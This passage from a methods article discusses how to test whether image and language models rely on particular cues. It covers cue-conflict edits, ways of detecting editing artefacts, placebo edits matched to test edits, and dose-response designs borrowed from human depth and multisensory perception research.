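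For cue-conflict stimuli, however, this kind of familiarity depends on which cues the classifier relies on, which is what the test is trying to measure. A classifier that uses only texture may represent a cat with elephant skin almost exactly as it represents an elephant, so the distance is small because the classifier ignores shape. Low confidence is no more reliable as a warning sign. Li and colleagues note that ordinary inputs can be ambiguous, and a conflict between two cues may reduce confidence even if the editing left no traces.

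Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2023), in *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples*, score edited data with two density models, one for features that distinguish the classes and one for the rest. In their illustration, the training data consist of red triangles and blue circles. A purple hexagon is unfamiliar in both colour and shape, and a blue hexagon only in shape. But scoring features separately misses combinations of familiar features that are absent from the data. If one model covered colour and the other shape, a red circle would pass both, although the data contain no red circles.

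### Training a classifier to spot the edits

A researcher who already has a set of edited inputs can let a classifier look for whatever distinguishes them:

1. Collect equal numbers of natural and edited inputs.
2. Set some aside for testing, keeping both halves of each contrast pair together so that the classifier can't exploit content it has already seen.
3. Train a new classifier on the rest to answer "natural" or "edited".
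4. Measure its accuracy on the inputs set aside.

An accuracy of 50% means this classifier found no usable difference between the edited and natural inputs. The two groups may be identical, or the classifier may be too weak or have too little data. An accuracy of 90% on each group means it labels 90% of the edited inputs and 10% of the natural ones "edited", so the groups clearly differ. Kaushik and colleagues obtained 77.3% for their revised reviews, which is between these two cases.

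High accuracy doesn't show which difference the classifier detected. If the researcher saved only the edited images in a new file format, the classifier might detect compression marks that don't affect the model under test. It might also detect the intended change. If every edit makes a review negative, the classifier can identify the edited reviews by their negative words, so the researcher should also edit negative reviews to make them positive.

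This method avoids the problem with coordinates. If p(x) is the density of natural inputs and q(x) that of edited ones, the ideal classifier gives "edited" a probability of q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). A change of coordinates multiplies p and q by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios for this reason, though they note that someone has to specify the second distribution, which here is the distribution of edited inputs.

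The classifier can also use the features of the model under test instead of the raw input. If its accuracy is high, traces of editing remain in the model's representation, where they could affect its output. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers of this kind to separate familiar from foreign images, but on difficult datasets even these could not do so completely.

### Asking people

Researchers can also show people a mix of edited and natural inputs, without saying which are which, and ask them to identify the edited ones or score how natural each input looks. The natural inputs matter because people who expect edits will call some untouched photographs fake.

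People and models notice different things. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, recalls that for any correctly classified image, countless others look the same to people but are misclassified. Some tests also need implausible content. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) edit pictures to contradict what is usually true, for example by changing the number of wings on a bird, and ask models about what is visible. A filter for plausible content would remove these images. Raters should therefore judge unusual content separately from signs of poor editing.

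Sun and colleagues also tested the models on the unedited pictures to check that the models could answer the questions. GPT-5 answered 78.3% correctly on the originals and 46.7% on the edited versions. Its score on the originals makes it less likely that the questions were too hard, but cannot show that the edited part of the image was as legible as the original. The main prompts also included a reminder of the usual fact, which may have contributed to the drop.

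### Is every new input outside the training data?

One objection to the whole idea of an unfamiliar input is that, by one geometric test, almost every new input is unfamiliar. The test is whether the input falls inside the dataset's *convex hull*, which consists of all weighted averages of its points. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull. It cites a theorem about points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 0 if the dataset has fewer than 2^(d/2)/d points. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points.

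Using a network's internal features doesn't help much. When Balestriero and colleagues kept only 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 features that a pretrained network computes for ImageNet photographs, 90%, 26% and 1% of test images, respectively, were inside the convex hull of the training images. Being outside the training data may seem harmless if models work well on ordinary photographs that lie outside the hull.

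The convex hull of the training data can differ from the data's support, which is the region where the distribution produces points. Suppose all the data lie on a circle. A new point from the same distribution falls outside the hull of any finite sample that doesn't already contain it. The circle's centre can lie inside the hull, although no data point is near it. Similarly, the average of two cat photographs from the data lies inside the hull but looks like a double exposure.

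Inputs outside the hull also differ in their distance from it. Yousefzadeh found that every CIFAR-10 test image lay outside the hull of the training images, at distances of 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter, averaging 10%. When the pixels in all the images were shuffled, the test images lay much farther from the hull of the shuffled training images. The range of possible pixel values limits this increase to about tenfold on average, although Yousefzadeh describes it as "orders of magnitude". Pixel distance is only a rough guide, since moving a cat across the picture changes many pixels without making the picture strange. Whichever measure researchers use, they should compare edited inputs with new natural inputs, which also lie outside the hull.

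### When the training data are undisclosed

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outside researchers use a stand-in, such as public photographs or web text. A low density or a large distance then shows only that an edited input differs from the stand-in. The real training data may contain many inputs like the edited one, including digital art, images from other generators or the test set itself. Sun and colleagues used both web images and AI-generated ones, and they do not assume that the models' training data lacked either kind.

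Restricted access to the model can also rule out some checks. Researchers need the model's internal features to compute feature distances, and its token probabilities to compute the model's own perplexity. Without these, they can still train a classifier to tell the edited inputs from the originals, but this compares the edits with the originals rather than with the training data.

### What a passing score supports

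If edited inputs follow nearly the same distribution as natural ones, a model must give each output about equally often for both groups. Suppose that no possible classifier could tell edited negative reviews from natural negative reviews with more than 55% accuracy, given equal numbers of each. The share that a sentiment classifier labels "positive" can then differ between the two groups by at most 2 × 55 − 100 = 10 percentage points. If it labels 20% of the edited reviews "positive", it must label between 10% and 30% of the natural ones "positive". In practice, researchers know only how accurate their own classifier was, and a better one might tell the groups apart more often, which would raise this limit.

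When the effect is small, a few faulty inputs can explain it even if edited inputs are rarely detected. If 5% of the edited inputs have an obvious fault and the rest are perfect, the best possible accuracy at telling edited inputs from an equal number of originals is 52.5%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. But if the model's answer changes on exactly those faulty inputs, the faults explain the entire effect.

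Resemblance to the training data also doesn't show that an edit changed only one feature. For example, the rewrite that made a film review more positive and 50 words longer could still be a natural review.

Cue-conflict stimuli can't pass a thorough test of this kind because they deliberately combine cues that don't occur together in the training data. A good enough classifier will detect even a flawlessly edited one. But a failing score doesn't show whether the model under test responds to the editing, and finding that out requires a placebo edit.

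## How do placebo edits separate the effect of a cue from the effect of being edited?

An edited input differs from the original in the value of the cue and in the traces that editing leaves. A *placebo edit*, or sham edit, disturbs the input about as much but doesn't change the cue, so comparing the edited input with a placebo-edited one removes the second difference. Drug trials use dummy pills for the same reason, because patients may improve after taking any pill.

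In the cat and elephant classifier, with its weights of a = 1 for shape and b = 1.5 for texture, traces of editing gave the conflict image (a cat's shape with an elephant's skin) a score of 0.3, which made the model look shape-reliant. As a placebo, the researcher can run the same style transfer on the cat photograph but use the cat's own fur as the new texture. Both cues still point to "cat", yet the score rises from 2.5 to 3.3. The rise must come from h, the model's response to traces of editing:

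h = 3.3 − 2.5 = 0.8

Subtracting this from the conflict image's score gives 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which restores the correct reading that texture has the larger weight.

### When subtraction gives the wrong answer

The calculation assumes *additivity*, meaning that editing adds the same amount to the score whatever the cues are. Suppose instead that style transfer blurs fine detail, which lowers the weight of texture from 1.5 to 0.5 in edited images, and that editing adds no separate h.

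| Image | Score if editing adds 0.8 | Score if editing cuts the texture weight to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural cat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Placebo (cat with its own fur) | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Conflict image | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Conflict image, minus the placebo's shift | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In the last column, the placebo lowers the score by 1, so the researcher adds 1 to the conflict image's score and gets 1.5. Combined with a + b = 2.5, this gives weights of 2 for shape and 0.5 for texture. The true weights are 1 for shape and 1.5 for texture in natural images, and 1 and 0.5 in edited ones, so the estimated pair is wrong for both kinds of image.

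Comparing the two edited images directly requires fewer assumptions. They differ only in texture, so the gap between their scores is twice the texture weight. The gap is 3.3 − 0.3 = 3 in the first case and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 in the second, which gives the correct texture weights for edited images, 1.5 and 0.5. The researcher needs to assume additivity only to extend the conclusion to natural images.

A second placebo can reveal some failures of additivity. If the researcher also gives the elephant its own skin, editing raises both animals' scores by 0.8 in the additive model. In the model with weakened texture, editing raises the elephant's score by 1 and lowers the cat's by 1. But equal shifts don't prove additivity. If editing changed the weights to 2 for shape and 0.5 for texture, neither placebo would change its animal's score, because the weights still add up to 2.5, but the conflict image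 would score 1.5 instead of −0.5.

### Asking the same question twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, two runs on an identical prompt disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A researcher who ran each version of a prompt once could therefore find that 32% of answers flipped after an edit that had no effect. At minimum, a test edit has to flip answers more often than this *re-query noise* does.

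Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five models that judge the work of image editors. In one test, each judge chose the better of two edited versions of a picture. A judge called qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two images, and 10.5% when they repeated the question without swapping. Repeating the question is a suitable control here because swapping the order changes neither the images nor the wording of the prompt. Most test edits do change the content of the input, so they need a placebo that changes it too.

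### Paraphrases as placebos

Yang and colleagues used paraphrases as placebos for edits to a patient's gender. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, leaving out those where gender is clinically relevant. When they swapped every gendered word, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. It changed 14.1% of its answers when they instead reworded one randomly chosen sentence in each question, so the first figure alone is not clear evidence that the model relies on gender. The gap is about seven questions, and one at least as large would arise about 27% of the time if the two edits were equally disruptive (p = 0.27).

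A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers less often but did show modest evidence of an effect beyond rewording. It changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases (p = 0.04).

A paraphrase is a fair placebo only if it changes about as much text as the test edit, because larger rewordings flip more answers. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whether patients could manage their problem at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%.

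They therefore match the placebo to each test edit. They measure the share of tokens that the test edit changes, then have another language model paraphrase the original message until the paraphrase changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, they keep the closest paraphrase that doesn't exceed the target share. For example, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms sometimes ache when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the message's 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase replaces "somewhat" with "fairly".

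### Comparing the two edits prompt by prompt

Counting flips misses any shift that leaves the answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities directly. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answer probabilities before the edit, P, and after it, Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · Σ P(k) · log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ · Σ Q(k) · log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

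The sums run over the possible answers k, and M is the average of P and Q. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.02.

Each prompt then has two divergences, one for the test edit and one for the paraphrase, and the quantity of interest is the difference between them:

Δ = JSD(original, test edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

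A paired t-test checks whether the average Δ is further above zero than chance would explain. Pairing matters because some prompts are close calls that almost any edit would shift. Suppose the test edit gives divergences of 0.30, 0.11 and 0.02 on three prompts, and the paraphrase gives 0.28, 0.09 and 0.01. Divergence varies far more between prompts than between the two edits, but Δ is positive for all three. In simulations, this kind of measure detected effects that flip counts missed, especially when the model gave nearly every prompt the same answer.

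Yang and colleagues used these methods to re-examine MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions whose creators had concluded that language models are sensitive to gender and writing style. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient's care. With five measures of change, this made 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 tests. Because that many tests would produce false alarms at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, Yang and colleagues required p to be below about 0.004. None of the gender tests met this standard. The only 5 tests that did were for colourful language with the smaller model.

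The five positive results may be overstated, because large edits are hard to match. Of the 196 test edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 had a paraphrase within the tolerance. Paraphrases for the rest fell short by an average of 27 percentage points. A placebo that is too mild makes the test edit look more effective than it is. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the effect of colourful language, since half of its paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target. The mismatch can't explain the negative results, because a milder placebo is easier to exceed.

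Re-query noise alone would have given a different impression. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each version of a prompt and compared the difference between versions with the differences they got after shuffling the 20 answers at random. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded re-query noise, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrases on any measure. (The two tests use different statistics, which may account for part of the drop.)

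An unmatched placebo can mislead in the same way. A simpler control added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the start of each description. On the question about managing at home, colourful language flipped the larger model's answers 10 percentage points more often than this sentence, but only 2 points more often than the matched paraphrase.

### Size and direction

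The tests on MedPerturb measure how much the output changes, but not in which direction. Suppose paraphrases shift a model's score by +1 or −1 equally often. A gender swap does the same but also lowers every score by 0.5, so its shifts are +0.5 and −1.5. The average size of the shift is 1 for both edits, so a test on size would find no difference. But the average signed shift is 0 for paraphrases and −0.5 for gender swaps.

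For this reason, Yang and colleagues ran a directional test on Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models had to decide whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. The researchers expected that changing a biography's gender to female would lower the score for "professor", measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Relative to the paraphrase, the score fell by about 0.5 in both models, which would lower a probability of 50% to 38%. The models were usually so confident that the shift rarely changed the answer, and gender swaps flipped the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

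This design also works when the test edit and the placebo are somewhat mismatched, because half the biographies were male and half were female. Suppose that swapping gendered words raises the score by 0.2 more than paraphrasing does, for reasons unrelated to gender. Swaps to female then shift the score by −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, and swaps to male shift it by 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Half the difference is (−0.3 − 0.7)/2 = −0.5, so the mismatch cancels. As with rewriting twice, this works only if the side effect is the same in both directions.

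The choice of placebo can still affect a directional result. In another test, GPT-2 Large, a much older model, decided whether to give patients pain medication. Changing a patient's race from white to Asian lowered the log-odds of treatment by 0.087 compared with a version that began with an irrelevant sentence (p < 0.001), but by only 0.004 compared with a matched paraphrase.

Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios for finding demographic bias in decisions, is harder to interpret. Changing a person's race from white to Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" from Llama 3.1 70B by an average of 1.00 across 70 scenarios. Neither this nor any of the other 13 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. But Yang and colleagues did not run the directional test here, so paraphrases may have moved the answers just as far without consistently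 favouring "yes", and race may still have had a directional effect.

### Placebos for edited images

For images, a simple placebo is to run the same editing software with an instruction to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses this control in a test where an image generator removes one object from a photograph. The model under test, Qwen3.5-9B, judges whether a sentence follows from the image, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows results for 500 image and sentence pairs, with the average shift measured as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three answer probabilities.

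| Order of the response | Edit | Average shift | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then explanation | Image reproduced without changes | 0.035 | 3.6% |
| Answer first, then explanation | Object removed | 0.096 | 9.4% |
| Reasoning first, then answer | Image reproduced without changes | 0.079 | 8.0% |
| Reasoning first, then answer | Object removed | 0.138 | 13.8% |

Removing an object had a clearly larger effect than reproducing the image, in both orders. But the placebo shifts were 36% and 57% as large as those from removal, so comparing the edited images with untouched photographs would have substantially overstated the effect of removal. The placebo shift may be larger with reasoning first because the model writes new reasoning for each image, and changes in wording can affect the answer.

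Removing an object requires the generator to invent the background behind it, but this placebo only reproduces the image. Removing an object that is irrelevant to the question is a closer match. Across two datasets and both orders, removing objects that another model judged relevant shifted the answers by 0.059 to 0.120 more than removing irrelevant ones. The study treats this comparison as exploratory. The two groups contain different pictures, and the relevant objects may also have been larger or more prominent.

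Huang and colleagues used a milder sham in EditJudgeBias, their benchmark for models that judge edited images. The judges rated each image from 1 to 10 on how well it followed the instruction, on its quality and on how well it preserved the rest of the picture. The researchers then added cues that should not matter, such as a small sticker away from the edited area or a false note that earlier reviewers had liked the result. For the sham, which they called "zero-dose", they saved the image again as a high-quality JPEG without adding a cue. They measured how much the ratings changed after this and how much they changed when the judges rated 200 unmodified items again, and used these changes to set two floors. A cue counted only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its effect was above both floors. For ratings of editing quality, 34 of 55 combinations of cue and judge passed.

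The floors varied widely between judges. The sticker changed kimi-k2.5's rating for following the instruction by an average of 1.05 points, far above its floors of 0.27 for the sham and 0.20 for re-querying. It changed gemini-3.5-flash's rating by an average of 1.48 points, which was below that judge's sham floor of 1.75. Still, the sticker lowered all five judges' ratings on average relative to the sham images, by 0.71 points for gemini-3.5-flash and by 0.63 to 1.04 for the other four.

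Making the colours more vivid changed gemini-3.5-flash's rating by 0.82 points, less than its re-query floor of 1.37, which suggests a problem with the floors. Any comparison between two runs includes re-query noise, so an edit shouldn't produce less change than repeating the question. The judge may have been less consistent when the researchers measured the floors, or the 200 re-queried items may have been unusually difficult. Alternating test edits with placebos on the same items, in the same session, would rule out both explanations.

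Even if a cue changes a judge's ratings more than a placebo edit does, the judge may not be biased. A sticker, for example, is an unrequested change to the picture, so a lower rating for preserving the rest of the image may be justified. Huang and colleagues checked that their cues left the requested edit intact, but they acknowledge that people would need to rate both versions of each image to separate bias from a fair penalty.

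### Edits inside the model

Researchers can also edit a classifier's internal values partway through its computation. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, run a classifier on an image and on a matched version without a certain cue, such as the water behind a bird. They then run it on the original again, but at one layer they replace the internal values at the cue's location with those from the version without the cue. They call the share of the cue's effect that this undoes its *withdrawability*:

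W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 with the water and 5 without it. If replacement at an early layer gives 5.3, then W = 2.7/3 = 0.9. If replacement at a late layer gives 7.7, then W = 0.3/3 = 0.1.

Wang and Lu also measure *locality*, the share of the difference between the two runs that remains at the cue's location. In 80% to 89% of cases, depending on the dataset and type of network, locality fell before withdrawability did. Information about the cue had begun to spread to other parts of the network's representation while replacing the values at its original location could still undo most of its effect. Replacement usually stopped working later, at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. They say that classifiers continue to use cues "after they are removed", but the removal happens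 midway through the computation, and a cue that is absent from the image itself can't affect the output.

A placebo matters here because the version without the cue is also an edited image. Suppose removing the water lowers the score by 2 and traces of editing lower it by another 1. Early replacement transfers both effects, so W is close to 1 even though a third of the total effect is an artefact. Later layers also combine values from different locations, so they would spread any local difference, whether or not it came from a cue.

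Three controls address different parts of this problem:

- A sham edit that redraws the background but keeps the water shows how much of the score change comes from redrawing.
- Replacing the values in a neighbouring region of the same size shows whether the cue's exact location matters.
- Replacing a random region of the same size shows how much any replacement disturbs the network.

The neighbouring region is a good control only at early layers, before information about the cue has spread to it. After that, replacing the region may also undo part of the cue's effect.

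### What each placebo matches

A placebo controls only for the disturbances it shares with the test edit.

| Placebo | What it matches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same input again | Random variation in the output | Every effect of changing the input |
| An irrelevant sentence in front | The presence of extra text | The size and position of the test edit |
| A length-matched paraphrase | The number of tokens changed | Which words change, and where |
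| Saving the image again | Compression by the file format | Visible additions and redrawn areas |
| Reproducing the image with the same editor | The editor's general traces | Flaws where the editor fills a gap |
| A cat with its own fur | Traces of style transfer | The oddity of a cat with an elephant's skin |

The last row matters for every cue-conflict stimulus. Giving a cat its own fur produces another image of an ordinary cat, which can't show how the model reacts to a combination of cues it has never seen. An image with a different unfamiliar combination would also have different cues, so it would no longer be a placebo.

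Paraphrases have a related weakness. Replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" changes one token, as does replacing "F" with "M", but the replaced words may not be equally important in the sentence. The comparison also applies only to the wordings the researchers used, because other ways of stating a patient's gender may have different effects.

### Why matching the placebo does not prove that the cue has no effect

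When a test edit has no more effect than its placebo, the cue may be irrelevant or, among other explanations, there may be too little data to detect its effect. A rough calculation from the p-value for the smaller model on MedQA puts the true difference in flip rates between gender swaps and paraphrases anywhere from about −2 to +3 percentage points. An extra 3 points would mean 30 more changed diagnoses per thousand patients. MedPerturb has only 100 patient descriptions, so a test on it would miss even larger effects.

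Even a careful paraphrase used as a placebo can change how severe a symptom sounds or how reliable the patient seems, and a model may be right to respond to that change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test edit must then have a larger effect to stand out from the placebo. They interpret their negative results as a failure to distinguish the effect of gender from that of the placebo, rather than as proof that gender has no effect.

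Two edits can also have the same flip rate but different effects. Suppose changing the patient from a man to a woman flips 14 of 100 decisions, all from "refer to a specialist" to "send home", while paraphrasing flips seven decisions in each direction. Both edits have a flip rate of 14%, but only the first shows a disadvantage for women.

Yang and colleagues checked that their method can detect a strong effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking the models "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than after paraphrases. But this is little evidence that the method can detect small effects. To argue that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then collect enough data to show that the true difference from a suitable placebo is smaller than that.

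## What does varying the strength of a cue reveal?

A cue-conflict image usually replaces one cue completely, for example a cat's fur with elephant skin. Testing a model on that image gives one point on its *dose-response curve*, which plots the output against the strength of a cue. In the cat and elephant classifier, full replacement lowered the score from 2.5 to 0.3. The score might have fallen steadily as the fur turned into skin, dropped abruptly at the first trace of editing, or stayed at 2.5 until the texture was mostly elephant. Testing only full replacement can't distinguish these cases, and it uses the version of the image that looks least like a photograph.

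### Small conflicts

Psychologists who study perception have a method that uses much smaller conflicts. People judge depth from several cues at once. On a curved surface with a spotted pattern, the spots look squashed where the surface slopes away from the viewer (texture), and they move at different speeds when the object rocks back and forth (motion). Young, Landy and Maloney (1993), in *A perturbation analysis of depth perception*, measured the contribution of each cue by making the two disagree slightly. Their method, *perturbation analysis*, assumes that perceived depth is a weighted average of the depths that the cues indicate. If motion indicates a depth d and texture indicates d + Δ, then

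perceived depth = (1 − w)·d + w·(d + Δ) = d + w·Δ

The weight of texture, w, is therefore the change in perceived depth divided by the change in the cue.

In *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination* (Landy, Maloney and colleagues, 1995), participants saw two simulated cylinders side by side and said which one extended further in depth. The motion and texture cues disagreed in one cylinder and agreed in the other. The researchers measured the perceived depth of the inconsistent cylinder by finding the depth at which participants judged the consistent one to be deeper half of the time. In one series, motion always indicated a depth of 6.6 cm, while texture indicated anything from 4.4 to 8.8 cm. Perceived depth increased linearly with the depth indicated by texture, by 0.46 cm for each extra centimetre.

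If the researchers had tested only one conflict, they would have had to assume that the line was straight. They could also have mistaken a constant error for an effect of texture. Testing several conflicts separates the two, because a constant error moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Small conflicts also resemble ordinary perception, where two estimates of the same depth rarely agree exactly.

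### Weights depend on reliability

A weight measured in this way is not a fixed preference for one cue. When Young and colleagues added noise to either cue, the weighting shifted towards the other. There is a statistical reason to combine cues like this. Suppose two independent, unbiased estimates of the same quantity have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If the first gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the average is

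w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂², so the variance is smallest when w = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). For any number of cues, the best weights are

w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ(1/σ_j²)

If two cues have standard deviations of 1 and 2, their weights are 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 and 0.25/(1 + 1/4) = 0.2. Shifting the weaker cue by 2 units moves the estimate by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The variance of the combined estimate is 0.8, lower than the better cue's variance of 1.

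People can come close to this formula. In an experiment on sight and touch, four people judged the height of a bar about 55 mm tall by looking at it, by feeling it between finger and thumb, or both. The visual display consisted of dots, and the researchers made it less reliable by scattering the dots in depth. They first measured the smallest difference in height that people could reliably detect with one sense. This was about 8.5% of the bar's height for touch, and it rose from 4% to 20% for sight as the researchers added noise. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations, so the formula predicts a weight for sight of

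0.085² / (0.085² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.82

without noise and about 0.15 with the most noise. The researchers then let people use both senses and made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. The measured weights were similar to the predicted ones, even though the noise level changed at random from trial to trial. None of the four noticed that the two heights ever differed.

The weights in such an experiment don't have to add up to 1. Landy and colleagues describe degraded displays in which the weights of texture and motion added up to significantly less than 1. They suggest that people were also using cues the experimenters had not varied, such as the visible flatness of the screen. Measuring each weight separately can reveal such other influences on the answer. A researcher who measured only one weight and subtracted it from 1 would attribute those influences to the other cue.

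### Large conflicts

Averaging two cues makes sense only if both describe the same thing. If a bar looks 55 mm tall and feels 54 mm tall, the eyes and the hand are probably measuring one bar with small errors. If it feels 20 mm tall, the hand may be on a different object, and the average would describe neither object. *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* argues that how people combine cues must depend on what they infer about the cues' causes.

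Suppose a cue has a weight of 0.2 in small conflicts. If the weight stayed the same, shifting the cue by 10 units would move the estimate by 2 units. But an observer who sees such a large disagreement might conclude that there is only a 10% chance that the cues have the same source, and so move the estimate by a tenth as much, or 0.2 units. A researcher who tested only this conflict would calculate a weight of 0.2/10 = 0.02, a tenth of the weight that applies in ordinary scenes, mostly because of how the observer decided whether to combine the cues at all.

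There is good evidence that people discount cues in this way. In the ventriloquist illusion, a voice seems to come from a puppet's mouth. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* describes how vision's influence on the perceived location of a sound weakens gradually as the sight and the sound move apart. For depth, *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex* cites a finding by Girshick and Banks that perception at first moved away from the more reliable cue, as averaging predicts, but returned to it as the conflict grew. In a test with only a large conflict, the less reliable cue would have seemed to have no influence.

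It is less clear how large a conflict has to be before people discount a cue. Landy and colleagues mention experiments in which the weights changed as the conflict grew and others in which they did not. A linear model fitted one dataset in which four depth cues ranged from full agreement to strong conflict. When only two cues disagree, their theory predicts that the weights will change but not which cue will lose influence. Earlier studies had suggested that people judging the direction of their own movement combine what they see with what their body senses, however much the two disagree. *Causal Inference in Multisensory Heading Estimation* (de Winkel, Katliar and Bülthoff, 2017) found evidence of discounting here too, with less tolerance for disagreement when the motion lasted longer. Researchers therefore have to test conflicts of several sizes to find where people stop averaging the cues.

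### Slopes and jumps

Varying the strength of a cue can help distinguish a model's response to the cue from its response to the editing itself. A response to the cue should grow with the cue's strength and reverse when the cue does, while a response to the editing may appear in full with the smallest edit. However, a neural network may not average or discount cues as people do, and large conflicts between cues may lie outside its training data.

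In the cat and elephant classifier, the score for an image with a cat's shape is 1 + 1.5t + h, where t is the texture and h is the effect of editing artefacts. The texture can now take any value, with 1 for normal cat fur, −1 for elephant skin and 1.2 for exaggerated fur. The table compares three possibilities for h.

| Texture t | No artefact | Every edit adds 0.8 | Artefact grows with the size of the edit |
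|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.88 |
| 1 (unedited) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.28 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.06 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last two columns agree at full conflict, where both artefacts make the classifier look shape-reliant, but they differ at low strengths. When every edit adds 0.8, the scores of the edited images fall by 0.3 for each 0.2 decrease in texture, which gives a slope of 1.5, the true weight of texture. Extending this line to t = 1 gives 3.3, while the unedited image scores 2.5, so the response to editing is 0.8. A zero-dose control would measure this response directly.

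In the last column the artefact grows with the edit, so there is no jump to reveal it. The slope is (2.5 − 2.28)/0.2 = 1.1 between t = 0.8 and t = 1, which is 0.4 too low, and (2.88 − 2.5)/0.2 = 1.9 between t = 1 and t = 1.2, which is 0.4 too high. Reversing the edit reverses the effect of texture but leaves the artefact positive, so the artefact cancels when the two slopes are averaged, and the result is 1.5 again.

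This correction fails if the artefact reverses along with the cue. If weakening the fur also blurs the picture and exaggerating it sharpens the picture, a model that responds to sharpness will produce a smooth curve that changes sign in the right place.

### Curves from recent models

In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the shape and texture cues in conflict images. They made a shape version of each photograph by smoothing away its texture while keeping the edges, and a texture version by filling irregular cells with random pieces of the photograph. They blended the shape version of one class with the texture version of another, in three proportions, and tested 43 image classifiers on the results. The last column shows how closely the models' ranking by shape bias agreed with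 their ranking on the style-transferred images of Geirhos and colleagues, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Weight of shape version | Weight of texture version | Images classified by texture (average) | Rank correlation with the standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 28.5% | 0.488 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 52.3% | 0.425 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 70.5% | 0.150 |

The models' use of texture rose steadily, as one would expect if they were responding to texture itself. But shape faded as texture grew stronger, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of either. All three blends are also heavily processed, so even the one with the weakest texture is far from an ordinary photograph and is a large conflict by the standards of perturbation analysis.

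The last column shows that the choice of strength also affects comparisons between models. If the models had kept the same order in all three tests, the three correlations would be identical. When the texture versions were instead made by shuffling square patches, the correlation fell from 0.203 at the lowest texture weight to −0.410 at the highest. At the highest weight, models that looked shape-biased on the standard test tended to look more texture-biased than the others. A ranking from one set of conflict images may therefore depend on how strong each cue was, a problem that also affects style transfer.

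The experiments in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) come closer to the psychologists' design. They gave models two cues to the same quantity: a picture in which a blob marks the value, and a verbal cue that states an interval. They varied the picture's reliability over six levels by changing the blob's width and the amount of pixel noise, and the cues disagreed by only 0.05 or 0.10. They then compared the weights each model used with the ideal weights, calculated from its errors with each cue alone. But in 39% of the conflict trials, the value in the picture lay outside the stated interval, which a model could treat as a contradiction even though the numerical difference was small. The paper also describes an earlier study that gave nine models a stimulus as both an image and text, and blurred only the image. Many of the models, but not all, then gave the image less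 weight, in line with the formula for reliability.

When a model has to choose between categories, there is nothing to average, because no answer lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) instead adds up evidence in log-odds:

log-odds of the text's answer = evidence from text + evidence from image + prior preference

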